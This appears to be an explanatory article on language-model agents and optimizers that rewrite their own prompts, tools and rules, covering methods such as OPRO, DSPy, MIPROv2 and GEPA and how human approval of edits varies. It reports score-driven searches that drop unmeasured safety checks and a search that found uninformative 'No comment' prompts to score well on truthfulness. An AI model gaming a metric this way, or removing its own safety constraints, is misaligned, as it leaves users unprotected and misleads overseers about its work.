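# Language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and operating rules

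## What these agents can change, and who used to change it

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop, gives it tools such as a database search or a file editor, and feeds the results back to it until it finishes a task. Its behaviour depends partly on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and partly on the instructions, tools and code around the model. At first, people wrote nearly all of that surrounding material by hand. Since 2023, researchers have built programs that write and revise it, and some agents now revise their own. The literature calls these agents self-improving or self-evolving. In most of the work described here, the weights never change, and an agent's behaviour changes because a person or a program has edited a text file or a few lines of Python.

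### The model and the harness

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email, and it keeps nothing from one session to the next. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists what additional software has to supply: a loop, tools, a way to choose what goes into the context window (the limited amount of text the model can read at once), and a way to carry notes across sessions. The loop shows the model the current state of the task, checks its output for a request to use a tool, runs the tool and returns the result.

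Engineers now call this layer the harness, though many papers call it the "scaffold". According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the equation "agent = model + harness" spread in early 2026 through a series of engineering articles for LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. For example, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

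Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the same division as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, where $\theta_t$ is the weights at time $t$ and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Control logic includes safety constraints, so a program with permission to rewrite all of $\Sigma$ also has permission to rewrite those constraints.

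Changing $\theta$ means training, which is slow and expensive. Changing $\Sigma$ means editing files, and a developer who dislikes the result can usually restore the old ones. These edits can still have a large effect. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold performance gap on one benchmark between harnesses around the same model. In the paper's own experiments, a frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, predicted criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and chemical precursors from product molecules. It averaged 27.4% accuracy with no worked examples in its prompt, 40.8% with all the available examples, and 48.6% inside a harness found by an automated search.

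The model and the harness are a little less separate than the equation suggests. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that developers train frontier models using particular harnesses. A harness that suits one model may therefore suit its successor less well.

### Prompts, tools, memory files and skills

The system prompt is the standing text that the model receives before the user's messages. It typically sets out the agent's role, its rules and the format of its answers.

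A tool is a function that the harness runs when the model writes a request for it. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. The model chooses among tools based on their descriptions, so rewording a description can change the agent's behaviour without changing the tool's code.

A memory file carries text from one session to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds in Claude Code: CLAUDE.md files, in which people write instructions and rules, and "auto memory", in which Claude records details such as build commands and a user's preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every session, though only the first 200 lines or 25KB of auto memory. The model treats both as context and is not forced to follow either. For an action that must never happen, Anthropic directs users to a hook, which is ordinary code that runs before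 a tool call and can block it regardless of the model's output.

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and published as an open standard in December 2025, the folder must contain a file named SKILL.md. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and opens any scripts or reference files as it needs them. An agent can therefore keep many skills without filling its context window.

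These agents can also edit model settings, which *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts as part of the harness. The settings include the rules for which model handles each subtask.

### A support agent and the person who configured it

Suppose a small online shop uses an agent to answer customers. The agent has a one-page system prompt and two tools. One tool looks up an account by name or email address and shows its orders. The other sends a refund to whichever card the customer names.

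A rule near the top of the page requires the agent to ask for the email address and the latest order number, and check that both match, before discussing an account. Another rule further down, under "Refunds", requires it to confirm that the person asking owns the account before sending money. The rules overlap, since an agent that properly follows either one will turn away a stranger who wants a refund on somebody else's order. Neither tool checks ownership, so these two rules are the shop's only defence against that fraud.

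One employee set all this up, doing three jobs herself. She chose the aims, which were quick answers, fair refunds and keeping strangers out of other people's accounts. She wrote the instructions. She also approved each change, which meant rereading the page, trying it on a few old messages and saving it. She added the refund rule after a fraud that nearly worked, but she never wrote down the reason. While she did all three jobs, she didn't need to, because she remembered why the rule was there and she decided whether to delete it.

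Engineers and researchers have worked in much the same way. Lee and colleagues describe practitioners who inspect failures, adjust their rules of thumb and try a small number of designs. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO was already generating and modifying its own problem-solving heuristics. But according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive heuristics by hand.

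### The loop and its formula

Automated methods turn the configurer's routine into a cycle:

1. Run the agent on a batch of tasks.
2. Score each run with a metric.
3. Show some of the runs and scores to a model, the proposer, and have it write an edit.
4. Run the edited agent and score it again.
5. Keep the edit if it passes some test, the acceptance gate; otherwise discard it. Then start again.

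For the shop, the tasks might be 300 old customer messages, each with a note of the correct outcome. The proposer reads the failures and finds that the agent keeps refusing refunds for late parcels because the prompt never mentions them. It adds a sentence about them, which stays in the prompt if the score rises, say from 71% to 76%.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper on a method of rewriting prompts, state the problem formally. With the weights held fixed it reads:

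$$\Pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu\big(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m\big)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \#\text{rollouts}\le B$$

- $\Phi$ is the whole system: the calls to the model and the code that orders them.
- $\Pi$ is the set of all its prompts, and $\Theta$ the weights of its models.
- $x$ is one task, here a customer's message.
- $m$ is whatever the evaluator needs in order to mark the result, such as a correct answer, a marking scheme or a set of software tests.
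- $\mu$ is the metric. It compares the system's output with $m$ and returns a number from 0 to 1.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution from which tasks come, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $B$ is the budget. A rollout is one run of the system together with its scoring, and the search may use at most $B$ of them.

The expression $\arg\max$ selects the prompts with the highest average, and the star marks them. The paper's general version also varies $\Theta$, so the same formula can cover training.

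Nobody can compute that average exactly, since $\mathcal{T}$ contains every message that the shop might receive, so a search has to estimate it from a sample. Each estimate uses part of the search's budget. With a budget of 3,000 rollouts, a search that tries each candidate prompt on 100 messages can compare 30 prompts. Using fewer messages per prompt would let it compare more prompts, but less reliably.

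An instruction affects the result only through this average. If no message in the sample comes from a stranger, the shop's ownership rules cannot raise the score and may lower it slightly by making honest customers answer an extra question. The configurer's third aim is therefore not part of the problem unless she remembers to put it into the tasks or the metric.

Some papers apply the formula to the entire harness. Lee and colleagues write $H$ in place of $\Pi$ and score the full record of a run, $r(\tau, x)$, where $\tau$ is the sequence of prompts, tool calls and replies. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) uses the same objective. For the shop, scoring the whole run could separate an agent that checked who was asking for a refund from one that didn't, provided the metric's author included that criterion. Scoring only the final refund would give both agents the same mark.

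The formula also does not account for permission. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the choice of an update using an estimate of its usefulness and a separate condition that represents the safety and authorisation evidence required before it takes effect. They argue that a high usefulness estimate does not supply that evidence. In a prompt search without such a condition, an edit needs only a higher score to be accepted.

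### Who proposes, who tests and who approves

Existing systems divide the configurer's work in different ways, and the main dividing line is when the editing happens and what it reaches.

**Search before deployment.** A developer starts a search with a working agent, a set of tasks and a metric. A model or program proposes edits, and the search scores each one on the tasks and automatically keeps or drops it. DSPy, a framework for building and tuning language-model programs, and GEPA both work this way. The developer decides at the end whether to deploy the winning version. By then, a typical run of Meta-Harness has evaluated about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. Meta-Harness uses a coding agent to propose the edits, and the developers tell it beforehand which files it may modify and hide the final test results from it.

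**Edits during deployment** grow out of an agent's real work for users, and who approves them varies widely. Claude Code's auto memory is on by default, and Claude decides which notes are worth saving. The documented procedure includes no scored test of a note and no step where the user approves each one, though users can turn the feature off.

In *EvoAgent* (2026), an agent can write to memory but can only propose a change to a skill. The server stores the proposal and shows the user every file the change would write. The user's confirmation applies to that stored copy, so the change that takes effect is the one the user saw.

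*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that classifies failures in the records of deployed agents and responds by rewriting a system prompt, repairing a tool definition, updating a skill or fine-tuning a small model. Each change must pass an automated evaluation before deployment, and if the evaluation cannot run, the change is not deployed. Changes to weights also need a human signature. Engineers can reverse these weight changes, but a learned judge checks them, and such judges can fail silently.

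Other designs leave more of the decision to people. *AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of high-performance computers, turns domain experts' corrections and written reasons into candidate changes. It promotes a change only if the cases it was meant to fix improve and a set of control cases stays stable, and human reviewers keep authority over everything that reaches production. *Agentic inverse design of spatially programmed materials* (2026) sets out a protocol in which a person first approves a limited trial. The agent runs the trial, restores the old method and reports, and a person then decides separately whether to adopt the change. The protocol is a set of written instructions to the agent, and the paper reports no measured gain from it.

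**Some agents edit their own code**, so the program that proposes a change is also the program being changed. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Current systems test their changes instead of proving that they will help. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) mentions the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of self-modified agents, and Self-Harness, which runs regression tests to check that proposed edits don't break what already worked. People may choose the tests and the overall limits, but in a fully automatic loop nobody approves individual edits.

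An agent that edits itself may still be unable to change its editing procedure. In EvoAgent, the review prompts and update rules stay fixed, so the paper does not claim recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the process that improves it.

### Which of these count as self-evolving

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) give a strict definition of self-evolving agents with three conditions. Some signal of success must guide the changes, so a program that only appends every conversation to a file does not qualify. The changes must persist across sessions. The agent must also decide when and what to change, without a person approving each step. People may still set limits, such as guardrails or restrictions on what the agent can change.

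This definition excludes AskALCF, the materials agent and the skill changes in EvoAgent, because a person approves each change. Auto memory persists and needs no approval. It qualifies if Claude's own judgement that a note will be useful counts as a signal of success, which it probably does, since Lin and colleagues accept implicit signals. Prompt search before deployment is harder to classify. Nobody approves the individual edits, but a developer decides when the search begins, and the prompt doesn't change after it ends. A literal reading of the definition would exclude it, but Lin and colleagues' list of qualifying systems includes AFlow, which automates the design of agent workflows in a similar way.

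Other surveys use looser definitions. Chen and colleagues require only that an agent's own experience update some reusable part of it during operation and so change its later behaviour. This would include systems where a user confirms the update. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, decline to set a rigid threshold and regard full autonomy without human intervention as a goal of the field, not yet the norm. Two papers describing the same software can therefore differ on how common self-evolving agents are. The condition about approval matters most in classifying systems, because it separates those in which a person still decides on each edit from those in which she influences edits through the metric, tasks and limits she set beforehand.

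## Searching for better prompts by score

Prompt search before deployment is the oldest form of this editing, and the simplest because it changes only the wording of a prompt. Researchers published the main methods between 2022 and 2024 and tested them on models that are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures below give little idea of what a 2026 model would gain. Current tools still use many of these methods.

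### Guessing an instruction from examples

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) described Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. A model sees a few inputs with their correct outputs and guesses the instruction that would produce those outputs. APE collects about 50 guesses, tests them all on a small part of the training data and drops the weakest. It tests the rest on further examples until only a few remain, then scores those on the whole training set. APE can also ask the model to paraphrase the best instructions and score the paraphrases.

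Zhou and colleagues tried this with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, on 24 short language tasks such as forming plurals. Averaged over the middle half of the results, APE's instructions scored 0.810 and human-written ones 0.749. The human instructions came from an existing dataset, whose compilers had checked them for correctness. They are easier to beat than instructions an engineer has spent an afternoon refining on the same model, so "human-level" in the title slightly overstates the result.

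The paraphrasing step added little. The pool of instructions improved for about three rounds, but the best instruction tended to stay the same, and Zhou and colleagues left the step out of their default method. Later methods replaced it with searches that make more use of earlier results.

The same paper contains an early example of a search that found high-scoring but unhelpful prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, some of the instructions it found let the model decline to answer. "No comment" counts as truthful, so these instructions scored very well on truth even though the answers gave almost no information.

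### Showing the model its earlier scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), which gives the proposer a record of earlier instructions and their scores. The proposer's prompt contains the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, along with three sample problems and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The proposer writes eight new instructions at each step. The program scores them, adds them to the record and repeats, for up to 200 steps.

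The main test of OPRO used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L answering the questions. The best earlier prompt, "Let's think step by step", scored 71.8% on the test set. OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%. On 19 of the 23 difficult reasoning tasks in Big-Bench Hard, OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points.

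These searches require many rollouts. Each candidate prompt ran on 3.5% of the GSM8K training set, about 260 problems, so a step with eight candidates took roughly 2,100 rollouts and a full run of 200 steps took more than 400,000. Much of that computation improved the score only slightly. The winning prompt appeared at step 107, but "Let's do the math!" had come within two points of it on the training sample at step 6.

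Small changes in wording had large effects that were hard to predict from reading the prompts. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but combining it with "Let's think step by step" produced a sentence that scored 49.4%, lower than either original. Good prompts also didn't carry over reliably from one model to another. APE had found a longer version of "Let's think step by step" that raised InstructGPT's GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%. On PaLM 2-L, the longer version scored 58.8%, thirteen points below the original. A developer who changes models may therefore have to search again.

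OPRO depends on the proposer finding a pattern in a list of scores, which gets harder as problems grow. Yang and colleagues also used OPRO to look for the shortest route through a set of points. With ten points, all three models they tried found the best route every time. With 50, GPT-4's routes were 11% longer than the best on average, and the other two models' routes were more than twice as long as the best. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) still treats OPRO as the representative method of its kind, and attributes the limits of such optimizers to the model misreading the structure of the problem or making mistakes in the search. For programs with several prompts, DSPy's researchers later used a statistical model instead of the language model to interpret scores, as described below.

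### Evolving the prompts that write the prompts

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) revises the instructions for changing prompts as well as the prompts themselves, whereas OPRO keeps its request to the proposer fixed. Promptbreeder maintains a population of 50 units. Each unit typically contains two task prompts, which the model applies one after the other, and a mutation prompt, which tells a model how to vary them. The program picks two units at random, scores both on 100 training questions, and overwrites the lower-scoring unit with a mutated copy of the other.

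For most mutations a model rewrites a task prompt $P$ under the direction of a mutation prompt $M$, or writes a new one from the problem description or from other prompts in the population. Sometimes the program changes $M$ first:

$$M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M), \qquad P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M' + P)$$

Here the plus sign joins two texts, and $H$ is the fixed sentence "Please summarize and improve the following instruction". If the new mutation prompt produces a task prompt that wins its contests, both prompts survive.

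With PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on GSM8K and OPRO scored 80.2%. Promptbreeder's evolved prompt for GSM8K was little more than the word "SOLUTION". The two searches used different training samples and Promptbreeder applied two prompts in sequence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of evolving $M$. Removing the operators that change the search itself is a better test, and Fernando and colleagues report that this lowered scores in nearly all circumstances. On a hate-speech classification task, evolved prompts scored 89% and a short handwritten prompt scored 80%.

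Fernando and colleagues also disagree with Yang and colleagues that a model can use scores. In Fernando and colleagues' preliminary experiments, the model did not understand the scores and copied existing prompts. They got more varied prompts by sorting the list of existing ones from worst to best while telling the model it was sorted from best to worst.

Promptbreeder only partly improves its own way of improving, because $H$, the order in which the program calls the model, and the metric all stay fixed. Current systems still evolve a population of prompts but usually use more information when mutating them. GEPA, which DSPy added in July 2025, has a model read the record of a failed run before it rewrites the prompt.

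### Criticism in place of a gradient

A score of 71% doesn't show which sentence of a prompt to change. When developers train a neural network, they use the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a textual imitation of the gradient.

Suppose a prompt $x$ leads a model to an answer $y$, and an evaluator turns $y$ into a loss $L$, which is a measure of how bad the answer is. Calculus passes the blame back to $x$ by multiplication, using the chain rule:

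$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

TextGrad replaces each factor with a call to a model:

1. One model criticises the answer $y$.
2. A second call shows a model the prompt $x$, the answer $y$ and the criticism, and asks how to improve $x$.
3. A third call rewrites $x$ to take in the advice.

The analogy holds for the route the feedback takes. In a system with many prompts and tools, criticism of the final output travels backwards through each step that contributed to it, and every component receives comments on its own part. TextGrad also borrows the use of small batches, and it can show the rewriting model earlier versions of a prompt, much as some training methods take account of earlier steps.

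The analogy between criticism and derivatives fails for the content of the feedback. A derivative is a property of a function and has both a size and a direction. If the function is smooth, a small enough step against the derivative will reduce the loss. A model's criticism has no size and may be wrong, and a sentence can't be rewritten by an arbitrarily small amount. When examples require different changes, their derivatives add up and partly cancel. TextGrad instead concatenates the criticisms, so the rewriting model may receive contradictory advice and have to choose which to follow.

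Yuksekgonul and colleagues call TextGrad's gradient a metaphor, and in their prompt experiments they also scored each rewritten prompt on a validation set, keeping it only if it did better than the previous one. GPT-4o wrote the feedback, GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and each run used 36 training examples. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. A DSPy search that only chose worked examples for the prompt matched TextGrad on sorting words and GSM8K, but reached 84.9% on counting objects. Adding DSPy's examples to TextGrad's GSM8K prompt gave 82.1%, so the gains from the two methods overlap heavily on that task.

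*TextualVerifier* (2025) tries to catch bad criticism earlier. It breaks the reasoning into steps, generates alternatives and takes a majority vote. Adding it to TextGrad's loss function raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4% and required an average of 5.9 model calls. GEPA also relies on written feedback, but it compares several candidate prompts, while TextGrad revises a single one.

### DSPy: declare the task and compile the prompts

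All these methods start from a prompt. With *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) wanted programmers to stop writing prompts by hand. The programmer instead writes a signature, a short declaration of what a step takes in and returns. For example, `question -> answer` is a complete signature. DSPy expands the field names into instructions and handles the reply's formatting.

A module applies some technique to a signature. `Predict` asks for the output directly, and `ChainOfThought` asks the model to reason first. The programmer joins modules with ordinary Python. The shop's support agent might have two of them:

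- `message -> request, account_query` works out what the customer wants and what to look up.
- `message, request, account -> reply, refund` reads the account and decides what to do.

The programmer then supplies some training inputs and a metric, and runs an optimizer, which the paper also calls a compiler. DSPy's documentation puts the minimum at five or ten inputs, which need correct outputs only if the metric uses them. The metric can be a simple comparison with the correct output or a whole program.

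The 2023 version of the compiler worked mainly on demonstrations, the worked examples that a prompt shows the model. It runs the program on training inputs and keeps the runs that pass the metric. Each module's input and output in those runs become a candidate demonstration. The shop's employee would only have to label each old message with the final refund decision, and the compiler would collect examples of good account queries without anyone writing them. This "bootstrapping" assumes that a run with the right result also had sensible intermediate steps, so a mistaken step can become a demonstration if the run still happens to end with the right result.

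Khattab and colleagues tested DSPy on GSM8K, using 200 problems for training and 300 for development. With GPT-3.5, a two-step program that reasons before answering scored 50.0% on the development problems without compilation and 80.3% with bootstrapped demonstrations. With reasoning examples written by people, it scored 78.6%. The paper's headline gain, from 33% to 82%, is larger because it also includes a change of program. HotPotQA questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. On its test questions, bootstrapping raised a search program's exact-answer rate from 31.2% to 39.6% with GPT-3.5 and from 31.3% to 36.4% with the much smaller Llama2-13b-chat.

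Some of the gains came from behavior the programmer hadn't specified. Bootstrapping raised the simplest GSM8K program's score from 24.0% to 44.0%, even though the program had no field for reasoning. Khattab and colleagues read the compiled prompts and found that the demonstrations led the model to reason inside the answer field. The metric checked only the last number in that field, so the added reasoning didn't lower the score. This was harmless here, but it would have broken a program that needed a bare number in that field.

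### How MIPROv2 searches 10,000 combinations

Bootstrapping does not change the instructions. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which searches over both instructions and demonstrations. The version in the DSPy library, MIPROv2, has three stages.

**Bootstrap demonstrations.** The optimizer runs the program on training inputs, keeps the successful runs and assembles several alternative sets of demonstrations for each module.

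**Propose instructions.** A model writes several candidate instructions for each module. The optimizer can give it summaries of the training data and the program's code, along with some of the bootstrapped demonstrations. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call this grounding. In their tests with an OPRO-style proposer, grounding was essential on two tasks and seemed to hurt performance on a third.

**Search the combinations.** The optimizer looks for the best choice of one instruction and one demonstration set per module.

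Suppose that each of the shop's two modules has ten candidate instructions and ten candidate demonstration sets. A complete program takes one item from each of four lists, which gives

$$10\times10\times10\times10 = 10{,}000$$

combinations. Running every one on all 300 old messages would take three million rollouts. A budget of 3,000 would cover ten.

MIPRO saves rollouts by testing most combinations on a small random batch. The shop could run 60 trials of 25 messages each, which uses 1,500 rollouts, and use the other 1,500 for five full evaluations. Bootstrapping would take extra rollouts. The search would test at most 60 of the 10,000 combinations, but this can work because there are only 40 separate items to learn about. Each item belongs to 1,000 combinations, so if the trials were random, it would appear in about six of them and be tested on about 150 messages.

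After some initial random trials, a surrogate model steers the search towards promising items. This is a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts how well an untried combination will score. MIPRO uses a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which divides the finished trials into a high-scoring group and the rest, then compares how often each item occurs in the two groups. Suppose that after 20 trials, the first module's instruction 7 appears in three of the best five and one of the other 15. Its rates are 60% and about 6.7%, a ratio of nine to one, so the next trial will probably include it. The estimator also gives every item a small starting weight, so rarely tried items still have some chance of being chosen.

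A score on 25 messages can easily be off by eight or nine points by chance, so the optimizer periodically runs the combination with the best average so far on the full training set. At the end, it returns the best of the fully tested combinations.

This design gives the method two weaknesses. It is good at finding items that help in most combinations, but bad at finding pairs that help only together. A particular instruction in one module and a particular demonstration set in the other occur together in 100 of the 10,000 combinations, so 60 random trials would probably miss the pair. The search also can't use what it learns about the first ten instructions to write an eleventh.

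Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared several optimizers on seven tasks. Llama-3-8B ran the programs and GPT-3.5 usually wrote the instructions. Each task had up to 500 training examples, and each optimizer had a budget equal to 20–50 full passes through them. The table gives average test scores over five runs. The "instructions only" column shows MIPRO without demonstrations, and "demonstrations only" shows bootstrapping with random search.

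| Task | No optimization | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotPotQA with extra format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| ScoNe (logic with nested negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Iris (classifying flowers) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
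| Iris with a misspelt prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease (yes or no) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

MIPRO has the highest average score on five of the seven tasks, though its lead on ordinary HotPotQA isn't statistically significant. Most of the improvement comes from demonstrations. They may help partly by showing the model what kind of answer to give, since the unoptimized heart-disease program answered a yes-or-no question much less accurately than guessing would. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues think good demonstrations do more than teach the format, because different sets produced very different scores.

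Instructions mattered most on the HotPotQA variant, where the required format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date or a place. A few examples can't convey rules like that. The optimizers couldn't find all the rules either, and needed a handwritten starting prompt that stated them.

### DSPy in use

DSPy is still under active development in 2026. Its timeline lists GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues tested against MIPROv2, and Recursive Language Models, added in December 2025. MIPROv2 remains in the library, and DSPy's documentation describes the same three stages. DeepEval, a toolkit for evaluating language-model applications, also has an adaptation of MIPROv2.

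DSPy's listed production users include Shopify, Databricks, Dropbox, JetBlue, Moody's and AWS. Shopify uses DSPy with GEPA to extract structured data from all the shops on its platform, reportedly cutting costs by a factor of about 550. Dropbox used DSPy to tune the model that judges whether a search result is relevant. AWS used it to move prompts from larger models to smaller ones, which is a natural use because some prompts transfer badly between models.

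DSPy's list of companies that use it is some evidence of adoption, but limited. The project compiles the list from companies that have spoken publicly or agreed to appear, so it is unlikely to include failed attempts. An earlier version described Sephora's use as "undisclosed". A company can also build with DSPy's signatures and modules without running an optimizer. Payne, in *If DSPy is So Great, Why Isn't Anyone Using It*, counts 4.7 million monthly downloads for DSPy and 222 million for LangChain, and blames the gap on unfamiliar, hard-to-learn abstractions. Download counts are a poor measure of users because they include automatic installations, but a gap that wide suggests that most developers still build their agents in other ways.

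### What the programmer still writes

With DSPy and MIPROv2, the shop's employee would no longer write the final wording of either prompt, choose the worked examples or mark the intermediate steps. DSPy would handle the formatting. She would still decide how many modules there are and what each takes in and returns, collect the old messages, and write the metric. For a job with many rules, she would also write the first version of the instructions.

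If she puts the ownership check in the starting instructions, MIPROv2 may propose versions without it. The score will rule those out only if the training messages include refund requests from people who don't own the order and the metric penalises paying them. The check is safer as ordinary Python between the two modules, because MIPROv2 changes instructions and demonstrations but not that code. The program then never reaches the refund step unless the email address and order number match.

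## Rewriting prompts from an account of what went wrong

GEPA (2025) and Microsoft's SkillOpt (2026), unlike MIPROv2, use failed runs to write better instructions. A model reads the record of a failure and rewrites the instructions to prevent it from happening again. Other researchers have since tested both methods on different models, with mixed results.

### What a trace adds to a score

Suppose the shop's agent refuses a refund it should have paid, and the metric returns 0. A pass-or-fail metric yields at most one bit of information per rollout. The same 0 could come from a failed account search, a misread policy or a reply in the wrong format. A search that uses only scores has to try many prompts and compare the results to tell these causes apart.

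The trace is the record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. Here it might show that the agent searched for "Liz Carter", found nothing and refused, although the account was under "Elizabeth Carter". One such trace is enough to suggest a new instruction to search by email address if searching by name finds nothing.

Agrawal and colleagues also use the text that an evaluator produces while scoring. For example, a program that marks code may get a detailed error message from the compiler before it returns a score of zero. GEPA replaces the metric $\mu$ with a feedback function $\mu_f$, which returns both the score and that text. Human evaluators can also write reasons for their scores.

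In an early experiment, GPT-4o wrote low-level programs for an AMD chip, and the feedback function retrieved the relevant page of the technical manual after each compiler error. The programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity without this help and 30.52% with GEPA. By design, the search used the same tasks for practice and scoring, so the result shows how well GEPA solves a fixed set of problems but provides little evidence about new ones.

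A diagnosis based on a trace can still be wrong, as TextGrad's criticism can. According to *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), by Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, basing each edit on a single trace also makes the instructions swing back and forth after unusual failures, and a fix for a new case can overwrite a strategy that already worked. GEPA and SkillOpt therefore show the proposer several runs at once and test its edits.

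### GEPA step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, starts with a working system whose prompts can be very simple. It divides the training tasks into a feedback set, whose traces the proposer reads, and a validation set, which supplies only scores. After scoring the starting system on every validation task, it repeats these steps:

1. Pick one candidate from the pool of prompt sets found so far.
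2. Choose one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the candidate on a handful of feedback tasks, and collect the traces, scores and written feedback.
4. Show a model the module's prompt and this record, and have it write a new prompt.
5. Run the edited system on the same handful of tasks, and discard the edit unless the average score rises.
6. Add a successful edit to the pool and score it on every validation task.

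When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

Testing on a small batch first limits the rollouts used on bad edits. With five messages in a batch and 100 in the validation set, the shop would use ten rollouts on a discarded edit and 110 on one that enters the pool. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, recorded a similar run on maths problems. The model wrote five new prompts, two of which failed on the small batch. The search used 445 rollouts, about 400 of them to score the original prompt and the three surviving prompts on 100 validation problems each.

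Agrawal and colleagues likewise found that validation took most of their budget. They suggest using fewer validation tasks, which would save rollouts but make the final choice less reliable.

### Why the prompt with the lowest average can survive

Step 1 doesn't simply take the best candidate. Suppose the pool contains three prompts, with these scores on four validation tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
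|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

GEPA finds the top score on each task and lists the prompts that reach it. Prompts A and C tie for the top score on task 1, A alone leads on task 2, B on task 3 and C on task 4.

GEPA then removes any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. None of these three prompts dominates another. A fourth prompt scoring 1, 0, 0, 0 would tie for the lead on task 1, but GEPA would remove it because C solves both task 1 and task 4.

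Finally, GEPA counts the tasks on which each remaining prompt leads. A has two, B has one and C has two, which makes five in total. Their chances of selection are therefore

$$P(A)=\tfrac{2}{5},\qquad P(B)=\tfrac{1}{5},\qquad P(C)=\tfrac{2}{5}.$$

B is the only prompt that solves task 3, perhaps because it contains an instruction that A and C lack. A rewrite of B might keep that instruction and fix the rest, but a rule that always picked the prompt with the highest average would never choose B for rewriting. GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average at the end, so B can contribute only through its descendants.

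Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule with a small open model, Qwen3 8B, on four benchmarks. Always developing the best candidate raised the average score by 6.1 points, and keeping the best four raised it by 5.1. GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4. But the rule can keep a poor prompt among the candidates because of a single lucky success, particularly on a task that no other prompt solves.

An optional step called Merge combines two candidates by taking some modules from each. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 1.1 points and lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.5. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to using the same timing and number of merges for both models, and suggest adapting both settings to each search. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) objects that Agrawal and colleagues never varied either setting to test this explanation.

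### From one line to a page of rules

Agrawal and colleagues used a program that searches twice to answer HotpotQA questions that draw on two articles. After the first search, one module summarises the results and another writes the second query. The query-writing module started with a one-line prompt: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

GEPA turned this into about a page of instructions with headings. Under the new prompt, the second query should target whatever is still missing rather than paraphrase the question, because the first search has usually covered only one of the things in the question. In the prompt's example, the summary has the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the second query should be for the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

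Most of this is information about the program that an engineer could also have written. The one-line prompt left out that a first search had already happened and what the second was for. The Madeira example looks more like something carried over from one training question.

These prompts are much longer than the line they replace, but up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which contain whole worked examples. The extra length can cost money. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' tests, GEPA's prompt raised the input from about 163 tokens (word fragments) per problem to 1,414. The model's answers became shorter, but it still processed 63% more tokens in total.

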